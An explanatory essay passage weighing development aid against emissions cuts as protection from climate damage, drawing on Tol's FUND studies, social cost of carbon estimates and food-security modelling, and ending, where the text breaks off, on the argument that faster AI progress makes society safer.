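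The 19 cents depends heavily on the discount rate. With a zero rate of time preference, each extra tonne of carbon costs the world $19.93, and a dollar of cuts avoids $1.00 of damage. At 3 per cent, each extra tonne benefits the world by $6.59, so a dollar of cuts does 33 cents of damage. This is because warming's early benefits, such as fewer deaths from cold in rich countries, outweigh the later harm. Even the 1 per cent figure is a small difference between much larger losses and gains, including a loss of $4.10 in Western Europe and a gain of $5.01 in the rich countries of the Pacific.

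Tol tested the African result at a price of $1 per tonne, where the two options are closest. He varied seven assumptions about how energy, water, farming and health respond to development, one at a time. The relative return on development changed by no more than 25 per cent, and emissions cuts did better only when air conditioning spread quickly. Across 11 scenarios for the economy and emissions, development was between 0.82 and 1.44 times as effective as cuts, and less effective in two. It tended to do worse where African incomes were going to rise fast anyway, since extra money helps most where people are poorest. Cuts also did better if warming spread infectious disease much less than expected, or worsened heart and lung disease much more.

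At $20 per tonne all these ratios are 20 times higher, so development comes out ahead by a factor of 16 even in the lowest of the 11 scenarios. The result for Africa therefore looks very secure against different assumptions about how damage responds to development, but none of the tests covered whether the dollar would produce that development.

Tol also compared the effects on overall welfare. In the model, cutting emissions by 10 million tonnes of carbon would cost $38 million at the world damage figure of $3.8 per tonne. He tested whether each poor region would be better off with the cuts or with a share of that sum as aid. All four were better off with the aid, even when he reduced the total to $18 million, the value of the cuts to those regions themselves. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because aid worth as much as the avoided damage makes a region as well off as the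 cuts would, before counting any protection the aid buys in Africa.

He advised targeting aid at water supply and at malaria and similar diseases, because general development also brings more air conditioning and heart disease. His result is therefore strongest for spending on health and water, which a donor can fund without knowing how to raise a country's growth rate.

*Climate Policy Versus Development Aid*, a later essay by Tol (2007), described the finding more broadly, as showing that a dollar of development reduces climate damage "substantially more" than a dollar of emissions cuts. He had found this for Africa but the opposite for Asia. The essay also puts the market price of European emission permits at about €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or €73 per tonne of carbon. At that price, ignoring the exchange rate, the 19 cents falls to about 5.

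### The same sum with a recent social cost of carbon

Tol's damage figure is tiny compared with later estimates. In its 2023 *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) averaged the results of three damage models, none of which was FUND. Its central figure was the Biden administration's $190, for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 and a discount rate that starts near 2 per cent. Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* also lists $120 at 2.5 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent. The research institute Resources for the Future (RFF) had arrived at $185 a year earlier, according to its *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the EPA took one of its three damage models from the same RFF project.

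If a tonne of emissions does $190 of damage, a dollar spent on cuts at $50 per tonne avoids $3.80 of damage, as in the earlier example. The table repeats this calculation with other official and academic values. The $1 and $8 figures come from the first Trump administration, which counted only damage within the United States, as the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) explains.

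| Estimate | Damage per tonne of CO2 | Damage avoided by $1 of cuts at $50 per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Tol, 1% pure rate of time preference | $1 | 2 cents |
| EPA 2019, US damage only, 7% discount rate | $1 | 2 cents |
| EPA 2019, US damage only, 3% | $8 | 16 cents |
| EPA 2023, 2.5% | $120 | $2.40 |
| EPA 2023, 2% | $190 | $3.80 |
| EPA 2023, 1.5% | $340 | $6.80 |

The dollars are of different years, but that matters little next to a range from 2 cents to $6.80.

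The US government has since abandoned the $190 figure. In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the federal working group's estimates of the social cost of carbon and told the EPA to consider dropping the calculation. In a memo of 5 May, the White House told agencies to stop using it unless the law required them to, and predicted that such cases would be "few to none", according to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025). In 2026 the EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and left the cost of the extra emissions out of its analysis, as Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* describes. These decisions don't by themselves show that $190 was wrong.

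An economist who helped produce the Biden estimate gives better reasons for doubt in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*. He argues that nobody can meaningfully predict how economies and technologies will develop over centuries, and that a modeller can get virtually any number by swapping one reasonable assumption for another. He still wants emissions cuts, because damage we can't measure may be large. The EPA thought its figure was probably too low, because it left out many kinds of damage.

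The $3.80 is therefore an illustration, and it can't be fairly compared with Tol's $1.75 because the two numbers don't come from the same model. The $190 is about 185 times Tol's damage per tonne, and some of the reasons it is higher would also raise the return on development. If warming kills more people than FUND assumed, for example, anything that protects people from warming is worth more. One of the EPA's three damage models builds on the Climate Impact Lab's research, in which rising incomes prevent more than half of the extra deaths from heat and cold.

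If a dollar of development still avoided only $1.75 of damage, emissions cuts would protect more per dollar wherever they cost less than about $109 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If the return on development had tripled to $5.25, that threshold would fall to about $36, and development would protect more than cuts costing $50 a tonne. A tripling is modest compared with the change in the estimated return on emissions cuts.

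### Where extra income reduces damage, and for how long

Anthoff and Tol used a later, 16-region version of FUND to calculate how climate damage would change in each decade if a region were slightly richer. The table gives some of their elasticities. "Gain" means warming brings the region a net benefit that year. The model gave no reliable figure for the United States in 2010.

| Region | 2010 | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
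|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.60 | −0.09 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Former Soviet Union | −0.23 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| North Africa | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| South Asia | gain | gain | gain | 1.19 |
| United States | no figure | 1.34 | 1.08 | 0.92 |

Among regions that warming harms, only sub-Saharan Africa and the former Soviet Union ever have a negative elasticity. In the former Soviet Union, the elasticity is negative only in the first decade, while deaths from diarrhoea fall steeply. In sub-Saharan Africa, it goes from −0.60 in 2010 to −0.31 in 2020 and −0.09 in 2030, and is positive by 2040. Malaria and diarrhoea make up much of the damage there at first. Once growth has greatly reduced both, most of the remaining damage rises with income.

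These figures imply an elasticity of about −0.2 for the mid-2020s, so a 10 per cent rise in African incomes would reduce climate damage by about 2 per cent, compared with nearly 6 per cent in 2010. If the model is right, most of the period in which Schelling's conjecture holds has already passed.

Anthoff and Tol conclude that emissions cuts are clearly the better way to reduce climate damage in sub-Saharan Africa from 2040 onwards, because cuts lower the damage in dollars and growth raises it. They acknowledge that growth still lowers damage as a share of income. At the 2050 elasticity of 0.29, doubling income would raise damage in dollars by about 22 per cent but reduce its share of income by 39 per cent.

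They describe their result as strong support for the conjecture in "very poor" societies, but poverty alone doesn't produce it. In their scenario, South Asia had a slightly lower income per head than sub-Saharan Africa in 2010 ($580 against $606), yet warming brought it a net gain through farming. Africa differs in FUND because so much of its climate damage comes from diseases that a little money can prevent. A country with few such diseases might get much less protection from the same growth.

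The timing also depends on a growth forecast. In the scenario, income per head in sub-Saharan Africa doubles between 2010 and 2040, and the elasticity changes sign when that income is between $984 and $1,248, in 1995 dollars. Anthoff and Tol call such forecasts "maybe questionable". They write that if some countries stay very poor, even small increases in wealth might remain the best protection there for the rest of the century. But those would be the countries where growth had proved hardest to bring about.

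### How much growth a dollar of aid produces

Neither FUND study shows that foreign aid makes countries grow, and economists have disagreed for decades about how much it does. The effect is hard to measure because donors send money to countries in crisis, which makes aid look harmful, and also favour well-run governments, which makes it look effective. Some aid, such as food in a famine, isn't meant to raise growth.

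The Center for Global Development, a research institute, argues that aid could make a visible difference to the poorest economies because they are so small. Low-income countries have a combined GDP of $458 billion, while aid to all countries comes to about $170 billion a year. Cutting emissions in developing countries will cost trillions over the next decade, so the same aid would be "a drop in the bucket". This comparison shows that aid could affect growth, but not that it does. It is also a weak argument against emissions cuts, because aid should be judged by the damage it avoids per dollar, and a small sum can do well by that measure even if it addresses only part of a large problem.

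The elasticity makes it possible to estimate how much growth Tol's $1.75 requires. For a small rise in income,

damage avoided = −elasticity × (damage / income) × extra income

Tol put the cost of 1°C of warming in Africa at 4.1 per cent of GDP. With the 2010 elasticity of −0.60, each extra dollar of income avoids about 2.5 cents of damage. To avoid $1.75 of damage, a dollar of aid would have to generate roughly $71 of extra income over the years.

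Development's ninefold advantage over emissions cuts in Africa seems to depend on aid producing a great deal of growth, or on the money going straight to health. Few investments produce that much growth. Suppose a dollar of aid pays for a road that raises local incomes by 10 cents a year for 50 years, or $5 in all. Even without discounting, the extra income avoids about 12 cents of climate damage, while a dollar spent on emissions cuts at $20 per tonne of carbon avoids 19 cents. This estimate is crude and combines numbers from two versions of FUND. If later warming made the damage three times as large, the road would avoid 37 cents and development would be ahead. But the estimate also favours development by using the most favourable elasticity in the table for all 50 years.

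Some aid is also spent on things that do little to protect people. Tol reports that around the year 2000, rich countries spent 7 per cent of their official aid on reducing emissions, and that little of this money was aimed at poverty. He feared that the UN's Adaptation Fund would instead be too strict about climate. Under the rules then planned, it would pay only for protection that a country needed because of climate change. It could buy bed nets for highland villages that malaria might reach as the climate warmed, but not for lowland villages that already had malaria. A dollar spent under such a rule would do less good than a dollar spent on an ordinary malaria programme, and might take nurses and nets away from that programme.

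### Large programmes and catastrophes

Both studies estimate the effect of a small change, so their results may not apply to a large one. The elasticity weakens as incomes rise. Doubling African incomes would cut climate damage by 34 per cent if the elasticity stayed at its 2010 value of −0.60, but by about 15 per cent using Anthoff and Tol's figures for each decade up to 2040, by which time incomes have doubled. The lower figure is approximate because some of the weakening comes from the warmer climate, not higher incomes. Further development protects less partly because earlier development has already prevented some of the harm, such as cases of malaria. Emissions cuts also have diminishing returns, since governments can start with the cheapest tonnes and must then pay more for each further one.

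The possibility of catastrophe mainly raises the value of emissions cuts. Anthoff and Tol left out all uncertainty, including unlikely disasters, and note that some economists consider these the real reason to worry about climate change. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide probably does $50 of damage, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the climate is far more dangerous than expected and the tonne does $5,000. The average is

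0.99 × $50 + 0.01 × $5,000 = $99.50

so leaving out the unlikely case halves the value of cutting a tonne. Higher incomes might help people survive such a climate too, but elasticities that depend on malaria and diarrhoea are no guide to whether they would. In 2007 Tol saw no imminent catastrophe and thought there was time to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Benefits that have nothing to do with climate

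The road in the example brings $5 of income and about 12 cents of climate protection, so the comparison leaves out almost all of its benefit to people. Tol says he did not try to answer the broader question of whether aid or emissions cuts do more good.

Discounted at 2 per cent, the road's extra income is worth $3.14 and its climate protection about 8 cents, a total of $3.22. A dollar of emissions cuts at $50 per tonne avoids $3.80 of damage, using the EPA's central figure. The two are close, and a slightly better road or slightly more expensive cuts would put the road ahead.

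This sum treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. The Biden administration's estimate did the same, adding up what people would pay to avoid damage, whether they were rich or poor. Giving more weight to poor people's dollars, as in the example of the farmer and the great-grandchild, makes the road a much better use of money than emissions cuts if its users are much poorer than the people whom climate damage would hit. If both groups are equally poor, emissions cuts remain slightly better. *Global development interventions are generally more effective than climate change interventions*, an online post that compares cash transfers with averting emissions, treats this weighting as the crucial question and concludes in favor of development.

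## Whether costly emissions cuts make poor people more vulnerable

Emissions cuts may still protect some people even if development would protect more per dollar. A more serious charge is that costly cuts leave poor people less safe than no cuts would, because the costs reach them within a few years while the milder climate takes decades to arrive. Economists have estimated the size of two effects that could cause this. Rich countries that cut their emissions may buy less from poor countries, which then have less to spend on health, and a carbon price may make food more expensive.

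### Malaria and lost exports

Tol and Dowlatabadi (2001), in *Vector-borne diseases, development & climate change*, used an early version of FUND to ask whether lost trade could cost more lives than a cooler climate saves. They looked at malaria, dengue fever and schistosomiasis, which mosquitoes and freshwater snails spread. In its central version, their formula for the yearly deaths that warming adds in a region is

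deaths = α × T × (3,100 − y) / (3,100 − y₁₉₉₀)

where T is warming since 1990 in degrees, y is income per head, y₁₉₉₀ is income per head in 1990, and α is the number of deaths that one degree would add at 1990 incomes. Once income reaches $3,100, deaths are zero.

For malaria in Africa, α is about 56,500 deaths a year, out of 66,000 worldwide. Suppose that African income per head was $600 in 1990 and has risen to $1,850 by the time the world has warmed by 1.5°C. With no change in population, the extra deaths are

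56,500 × 1.5 × (3,100 − 1,850) / (3,100 − 600) ≈ 42,400

a year, half as many as if incomes had stayed at $600. Now suppose that a climate policy leaves African incomes 3 per cent lower. Deaths rise by 4.4 per cent, and the policy has to prevent about 0.06°C of warming by the same year to make up for it. The formula is most sensitive just below the cut-off. At $3,000, a 3 per cent loss of income nearly doubles the deaths, though from a small number.

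With the population and incomes of 1990, warming eventually adds about 250,000 deaths a year from the three diseases in the model. Population growth raises that to more than 700,000. Economic growth then brings it below 150,000, and to zero by about 2080.

In the model, the cost of emissions cuts rises with the square of their size, so a 1 per cent cut costs about 0.02 per cent of GDP and a 10 per cent cut about 2 per cent. Tol and Dowlatabadi used results from a trade model by Babiker, Maskus and Rutherford to estimate how much of this cost spreads to poor countries. For every 1 per cent of income that rich countries lose, Africa loses 2.9 per cent, the Middle East 10 per cent, and South and South-East Asia 0.5 per cent. Africa loses so much because Nigeria and Libya export oil and many of the continent's other exports are raw commodities.

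The table shows how deaths between 2000 and 2100 would change if rich countries cut their emissions every year from 2000 to 2009. Cuts of 3 per cent a year are roughly what the Kyoto Protocol required.

| Cuts by rich countries | Deaths if trade is unaffected | Deaths if poor countries lose trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | −2% (200,000 lives saved) | −1% (100,000 lives saved) |
| 3% a year | −4% (400,000 lives saved) | +4% (about 400,000 more deaths) |

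Lost trade adds about 1 percentage point to deaths when the cuts are small and 8 points when they are large. This roughly matches the cost formula, in which tripling the cuts makes them nine times as expensive. The benefit from a cooler climate only doubles, so a modest policy helps overall but an ambitious one does harm.

The result therefore depends on what emissions cuts cost. If they cost half as much, the 8 points would shrink to about 4, and cuts of 3 per cent a year would not change the number of deaths. Clean electricity has become so much cheaper since 2001 that a similar policy today might well save lives.

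Even the emissions cuts that save lives are an expensive way to save them. Tol and Dowlatabadi put the cost of the smaller cuts at roughly $250,000 per life saved, or $450,000 with the loss of trade. They add that slowing climate change has other benefits, which these figures leave out.

### How far to trust the malaria result

Very little evidence supports the $3,100 cut-off. Tol and Dowlatabadi fitted a line to the incomes and death rates of the Middle East, Latin America, and South and South-East Asia, and left out Africa and China because neither fitted. They therefore used averages from three other regions to estimate the income at which malaria disappears from Africa, where most of the deaths occur. They widened the margin of error to $1,000 either side to allow for this, and call their evidence for comparing countries in this way "very weak".

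The trade losses are also uncertain. Some other models that Tol and Dowlatabadi mention gave similar but smaller losses, and one showed poor countries gaining slightly. The harm to poor people also depends on who loses the money. When rich countries burn less oil, its price falls, which hurts exporters and helps importers. Tol wrote in 2007 that lower energy exports may worry a country's elite without necessarily affecting the poor. In the malaria model, however, a dollar of lost oil income in Nigeria harms health care as much as a dollar lost by ordinary households.

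The model makes emissions cuts look better than they should by counting only the deaths that warming causes. A smaller health budget also harms people who would have caught malaria in any climate, and including them, according to Tol and Dowlatabadi, would "seriously tilt the balance" against cutting emissions. But the model also leaves out some benefits of a cooler climate, such as better harvests and less severe floods and heatwaves. Tol and Dowlatabadi call the paper "only a first cut at the problem".

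The research had support from the US National Science Foundation, Carnegie Mellon University, the Electric Power Research Institute, ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute. Oil companies had an obvious interest in the conclusion. That is a good reason to examine the assumptions closely, which the paper states openly, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

### Disease comes early and the benefit of cuts comes late

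In *Infectious Disease, Development, and Climate Change*, Tol, Ebi and Yohe (2006) dropped the single income cut-off. They related infant mortality in 49 countries to income, literacy and extreme poverty, and assumed that malaria would fall in step with infant mortality. In Nigeria, warming alone would cause about 40,000 extra malaria deaths in 2100. Population growth would raise this to almost 100,000, but development would reduce it to just over 1,000.

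Before that, Nigeria's malaria deaths from climate change peak around 2035 at eight times their level in 2000. Emissions cuts can do little about this peak because they hardly change the climate in their first decades. Growth is also too slow to prevent it, so Tol and colleagues recommend measures such as bed nets and indoor spraying. They warn against assuming that development will automatically bring better health care.

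Their long-run optimism comes partly from the scenario, in which the purchasing power of West African incomes rises thirtyfold over the century. Even with that growth, Niger, where 14 per cent of adults could read, has nearly five times as many of these deaths in 2100 as in 2000. The effect of income is also uncertain. Two of the estimates they compare have elasticities of −0.85 and −2.65, so doubling income would reduce malaria deaths by 45 per cent or by 84 per cent. The calculation supports the claim that growth protects people from malaria, but it can't show that emissions cuts put them in danger, because it leaves out the cost of those cuts.

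*The Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction* (Tol 2005), which also uses FUND, does include the cost. It compares five limits on greenhouse gas concentrations, measured in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent. The table shows sub-Saharan Africa's worst yearly damage under four of these limits, as a share of GDP. "Market" damage includes farming, water and energy, and most of the rest is disease.

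| Limit | Highest warming | Worst market damage | Worst other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emissions cuts | 6.7°C | 3.08% | 4.66% |
| 850 ppm | 3.9°C | 1.11% | 4.66% |
| 650 ppm | 3.0°C | 0.63% | 4.66% |
| 550 ppm | 2.5°C | 0.34% | 4.67% |
| 450 ppm | 1.8°C | 0.07% | 4.92% |

Under most of the limits in the table, emissions cuts greatly reduce Africa's market damage and leave disease as it was. Disease gets clearly worse only under the strictest limit, and Tol attributes this to the cost of the cuts crowding out public health care. The two kinds of damage peak in different decades, so adding them would be misleading. But extra disease damage of a quarter of a per cent of GDP in the early decades looks small beside the 3 per cent of market damage avoided later, unless one cares much more about people alive now.

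The bottom row also depends on how expensive deep cuts are. In this version of FUND, no source of clean energy is available in unlimited amounts at a fixed cost, and a country that cut its emissions by 80 to 85 per cent would "completely ruin its economy". These assumptions were already pessimistic compared with those of other models. By Fankhauser and Stern's figures, the world had passed 450 ppm by 2016, so meeting that limit would now require removing carbon dioxide from the air.

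### When a carbon price makes food more expensive

Emissions cuts could hurt poor people even without slowing growth, by raising food prices. A family that spends half its income on food suffers when those prices rise by a fifth.

Hasegawa, Fujimori and colleagues (2018), in *Risk of increased food insecurity under stringent global climate change mitigation policy*, compared this danger with the effect of warming on harvests, using eight models of world farming. To represent climate policy, they charged the same price for a tonne of emissions in every country and every sector, including farming. This raises food prices in three ways:

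- Farmers pay for the emissions from their cattle, rice fields and fertiliser.
- Clearing forest for new fields becomes expensive, which pushes up the rent on existing farmland.
- Power stations and fuel companies want more crops to burn instead of coal and oil, and these crops compete with food for land.

The table shows the effects in 2050, compared with a world that has today's climate and no climate policy. The scenario assumes middling economic growth.

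| | More people at risk of hunger | Range across models | Change in food per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of 2.7°C by 2100, no carbon price | 24 million | 2–56 million | −45 kcal |
| Warming below 2°C by 2100, uniform carbon price | 78 million | 0–170 million | −110 kcal |

The second row includes the harm from the warming that remains, but the carbon price causes most of the increase. Of the 78 million people, 16 million are in South Asia and 12 million in sub-Saharan Africa.

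The models assume that food is unevenly spread within each country, so that many people live just above the line between enough and too little. A fall of 110 kcal in the average, about the energy in a large banana, can therefore leave many more people hungry. In a country where the average person has 2,400 kcal a day and needs at least 1,800, a fairly typical spread puts about 15 per cent of people below the minimum. If the average drops by 5 per cent to 2,290 kcal and the spread stays the same, the share rises by a third, to nearly 20 per cent.

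The comparison ends in 2050, which favours doing nothing. The two scenarios differ by less than a degree of warming even in 2100, and by much less in 2050, so most of the benefit to harvests from cutting emissions comes after the calculation stops. But the carbon price is already high by 2050. Most of the models also assume a fixed path for economic growth, so they leave out any income that poor countries would lose to heat.

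Most of these models also make a more important assumption, that none of the large revenue from a carbon price reaches the people who can no longer afford enough food. The economists write that their result should not be taken to suggest that climate policy does "more harm than good in general", and they call for safety nets and more careful policy design.

In *A multi-model assessment of food security implications of climate change mitigation*, Fujimori, Hasegawa and colleagues (2019) give a higher estimate of 160 million more people at risk of hunger in 2050 under what they call "carelessly designed" policies. They left out the effect of warming on harvests, so their figure can't be compared with the 24 million in the table. It measures what a carbon price could do by itself, without measures to soften its effects.

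Higher food prices normally help farmers who have food to sell, and many of the world's poor are farmers. Fujimori and colleagues doubt that farmers would gain much in this case, because the extra money goes to the carbon tax and to landowners. Sub-Saharan Africa also imports much of its staple food.

### What it would cost to undo the harm

According to Fujimori and colleagues, preventing the extra hunger would cost about 0.18 per cent of world GDP in 2050. The same share of today's world economy, which is somewhat more than $100 trillion, would be around $200 billion a year, a little more than all current foreign aid.

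The cost depends on how governments go about it. In the accepted manuscript of the paper, Fujimori and colleagues compare three methods under a 2°C limit or the stricter limit of 1.5°C. (The manuscript gave 110 million for the extra people at risk, which the published version raised to 160 million, so these costs may have changed a little too.)

| Method | Cost with a 2°C limit | Cost with a 1.5°C limit |
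|---|---|---|
| Subsidise all food until prices are back to normal | 0.51% of world GDP | 0.63% |
| Give people the food they have stopped buying | 0.12% | 0.19% |
| Give food only to people at risk of hunger | about 0.01% | about 0.01% |

The first method costs so much because people keep buying most of their food when it gets more expensive. Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on food, prices rise by 20 per cent, and people buy 4 per cent less. A subsidy has to cover the price rise on everything they eat, which costs $20 million. Replacing the missing 4 per cent at the new price costs only $4.8 million. Helping only the hungry is far cheaper still, but the table leaves out the cost of finding them, and many poor countries keep no register of who they are.

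Keywan Riahi, one of the paper's co-authors, says in NIES's *Weighing up trade-offs between food security and climate mitigation* (2019) that climate policies must "shield the poor", and that their costs will be relatively small if governments manage them properly.

Revenue from a carbon price could compensate poor people for the costs it imposes on them. In *Combining ambitious climate policies with efforts to eradicate poverty*, Soergel and colleagues (2021) projected that 350 million people would be in extreme poverty in 2030 if past trends continued. Policies strict enough to meet the 1.5°C goal would add 50 million. If each government also shared its carbon revenue equally among its citizens, the number in extreme poverty would be 6 million lower than with no climate policy.

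Sharing the revenue from a carbon charge equally can leave poor people better off because they emit less than average. Suppose a country charges $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide and its average citizen emits two tonnes a year. Everyone gets $100 back. A poor person who emits half a tonne pays $25 in higher prices and gains $75 overall.

This works less well in the poorest countries. If the average person emits only 0.2 tonnes, the payment is $10 a year. That still covers the carbon a poor person pays for directly, but it might not cover the higher price of imported grain. Soergel and colleagues found that adding money from abroad would reduce poverty substantially, including in sub-Saharan Africa.

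### Whether the money would reach poor people

A government can return carbon revenue to its own citizens fairly easily if it can send everyone a payment. For several years, Canada paid most of the revenue from its fuel charge back to households. Many households got back more than they paid, but the charge was still unpopular, and the government abolished it for consumers in 2025. Returning the money may therefore protect poor people from the cost of a carbon charge without winning the charge enough political support to last.

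Transfers between countries are harder. Tol and Dowlatabadi thought that compensating developing countries for their lost income would raise the cost of rich countries' emissions cuts by about 80 per cent. They also considered a world market in emission permits, which never came about. Every person would have had roughly the same allowance, and poor countries could have sold what they didn't use. Economic models at the time put the sales from poor to rich countries at $8 billion to $13 billion a year under the Kyoto Protocol. That was far more than most of the sellers spent on health, but Tol and Dowlatabadi worried that corrupt officials might keep the money.

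In 2009, rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate projects in developing countries. By the OECD's count, they reached that sum two years late, and largely through loans. Loans for projects such as wind farms don't help families pay for food. This record gives little reason to expect rich countries to compensate poor people abroad for higher food prices, so a climate policy that would harm poor people without such payments should probably count as harmful until someone has arranged them.

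### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union's carbon charge on imports resembles the trade channel in the malaria model. Since January 2026, it has applied to steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. European producers already pay for their emissions, and the charge is meant to stop them from losing business to foreign competitors who don't. Imports from the least developed countries are not exempt.

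Making a tonne of steel might emit two tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the carbon price in Europe is €75, the full border charge is €150, a quarter of the price of steel that may sell for €600 a tonne. The EU is phasing the charge in until 2034, so exporters pay only a fraction of it at first. If the exporting country has its own carbon price of €20, the charge falls by €40 and that country's government keeps the €40. This gives poor countries a reason to set their own carbon price, which would raise some revenue to spend on clinics, whereas the money from the border charge stays in Europe.

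Most of the world's poorest people don't depend on these industries. Farmers who grow coffee or cocoa for Europe are unaffected, as are countries whose main export is oil. The harm falls mainly on a few countries that sell Europe a lot of metal or fertiliser, and it could be serious for them.

The trade model behind the malaria study gives only limited guidance on border charges. Babiker and his co-authors tested tariffs on goods that take a lot of energy to make. For each 1 per cent of income that rich countries lost, Africa lost 2.4 per cent with the tariffs and 3.4 per cent without them. These ratios don't show whether border charges help Africa, because the tariffs may also change how much rich countries lose. The tariffs also differed from the EU's charge, which an exporter can reduce by making cleaner steel.

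### Aid money spent on emissions cuts

Climate policy can affect poor people more directly if governments pay for it out of the aid budget. Around 2000, 7 per cent of official aid went to emissions cuts. Investment in emissions cuts in developing countries then rose twentyfold between 2000 and 2006, but Tol could find no information on who paid for the increase. Much of the investment went through the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol that let rich countries pay for cuts in poor ones and count them as their own. Tol cites research suggesting that most of this money was redirected aid. A 2 per cent levy on the scheme was to finance the UN's Adaptation Fund, so Tol considered the fund a tax on development aid.

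Diverting aid to emissions cuts could do a lot of damage. Saving a life costs $1,160 through Gavi's vaccines and $250,000 through emissions cuts at $50 a tonne. At those rates, moving $1 billion from vaccines to cuts would lead to about 860,000 more deaths and save 4,000 lives by the end of the century. The real gap is probably smaller, because the next billion dollars of vaccines may save fewer lives than the last, but it would have to shrink by a factor of more than 200 for the exchange to break even on lives.

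An aid project labeled as climate spending may not have taken money from vaccines. The government might have raised extra money for it, or taken the money from a road that few people would have used. Some projects both help poor people and avoid emissions. Tol, for example, recommends solar power for places with no electricity grid, where it is the best way to get electricity. Paying for emissions cuts does harm when the money would otherwise have saved lives, and this is more likely now than in 2007 because aid budgets are shrinking.

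### Which policies the finding applies to

Exempting poor countries from emissions cuts would remove some of the harm. In Tol and Dowlatabadi's model, even without any effect on trade, African deaths from the three diseases rise by 0.15 per cent if Africa cuts its own emissions by 1 per cent a year for a decade. They fall by 0.18 per cent if the United States and Canada make cuts of the same size. In Tol's 2005 study, the strict limit that worsened African disease required every region to cut emissions until cutting another tonne cost the same everywhere. Disease in poor regions was largely unaffected by policies under which regions start cutting only when they reach a certain income, such as $5,000 per head. Those policies were also less strict overall, so the exemption can't explain all of the difference.

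Hasegawa and colleagues warn that if some regions or sectors are exempt from emissions cuts, the rest must make larger and more expensive ones, and a 2°C limit may become unreachable. An exemption also can't protect a poor country from rising world food prices. If Europe burns more crops as fuel, grain becomes more expensive in Lagos whether or not Nigeria has a carbon price. Tol thought in 2007 that European and American demand for biofuels might already be raising food prices, even though biofuels met only a small part of the demand for energy. Higher food prices hurt the urban poor, although farmers gain from them.

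Some emissions cuts in farming need not make food scarcer. According to Hasegawa and colleagues, developing countries account for 75 per cent of the world's emissions from cattle, sheep and other ruminants but produce only half of its milk and beef. A farmer who gets as much milk from three healthy cows as from six thin ones earns more and emits less. Helping farmers do this is slower and more complicated than taxing the cows, but a tax alone may simply make milk too expensive for poor families.

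The claim that emissions cuts make poor people more vulnerable is therefore strongest for a carbon price that covers food in poor countries and returns none of the revenue, for fuel crops that displace food, and for cuts paid for out of health aid. It may also be true of very expensive cuts in rich countries, but the evidence for that is a malaria model with a doubtful income cut-off and trade estimates from the 1990s. The claim is not a reason to oppose a carbon price whose revenue goes back to the people who pay it, or a rich country's switch from coal to cheaper solar power.

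## The parallel argument that faster AI progress makes society safer

Opponents of slowing AI, like opponents of costly emissions cuts, argue that a policy meant to keep people safe would delay the things that protect them. James Pethokoukis, an American commentator on economic policy, writes in *AI acceleration* (Faster, Please!) that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all."

People who hold this view argue that faster progress should bring better defensive tools, such as new vaccines, sooner. They say it should also make society richer, and richer people are willing to spend more on safety. Finally, they argue that it may shorten a dangerous period in which people are able to destroy themselves but not yet able to prevent it.

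Pethokoukis's argument relies mostly on wealth. "Rich, technologically advanced nations have options," he writes, because they can put money and know-how into problems as they come up, if their governments are adequate. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article by Web Smith in a business newsletter, puts more weight on speed: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Smith's evidence is that brands survive a disruption by launching products faster. But when a brand launches the wrong product and goes bankrupt, its competitors carry on, whereas a civilisation has no competitors to replace it.

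Both writers draw on *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the most careful version of the argument. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee known for predicting that AI would soon match humans. They ask whether faster progress in technology generally, with AI as one example, makes an existential catastrophe more likely. They define such a catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

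None of these writers links the argument to growth as a form of climate adaptation, although Pethokoukis's remark about rich nations is very close to Schelling's conjecture. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare their theory with the "environmental Kuznets curve", in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to care about clean air. That fall in pollution is more like cutting emissions than adapting. Safety spending in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can resemble either, since it includes bans on risky production as well as services such as pandemic detection.

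### Speeding up everything or only the defences

A person can want defensive technology to advance faster without wanting all technology to go faster. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took this position in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism. He called it "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wanted more work on vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information, because these help defenders more than attackers and don't require one powerful authority to protect everybody. In a 2025 follow-up, he discussed a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

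Suppose that danger is proportional to the power of attackers' tools divided by the power of defenders' tools. If general progress doubles the power of both, the danger stays the same, but if only the defenders' tools become twice as powerful, it halves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this point, writing that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of research. Their model is about speeding up all technologies together, so it neither supports nor undermines Buterin's proposal.

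Buterin's approach is harder to apply to AI than to vaccines. A model that finds security holes for a bank to repair can also find them for a thief, so speeding up defensive uses may also speed up attacks.

### Less time at each level of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model that has no safety policy. The hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe per year, depends only on what technology exists. The risk is therefore a state risk, a term that *State vs. step risk* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The longer people stay in a risky state, the more risk they accumulate. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029.

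If a certain level of technology brings a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, a society that stays there for 20 years faces a risk of about 2 per cent. If it moves on after 10 years, it faces about 1 per cent. Over the whole future,

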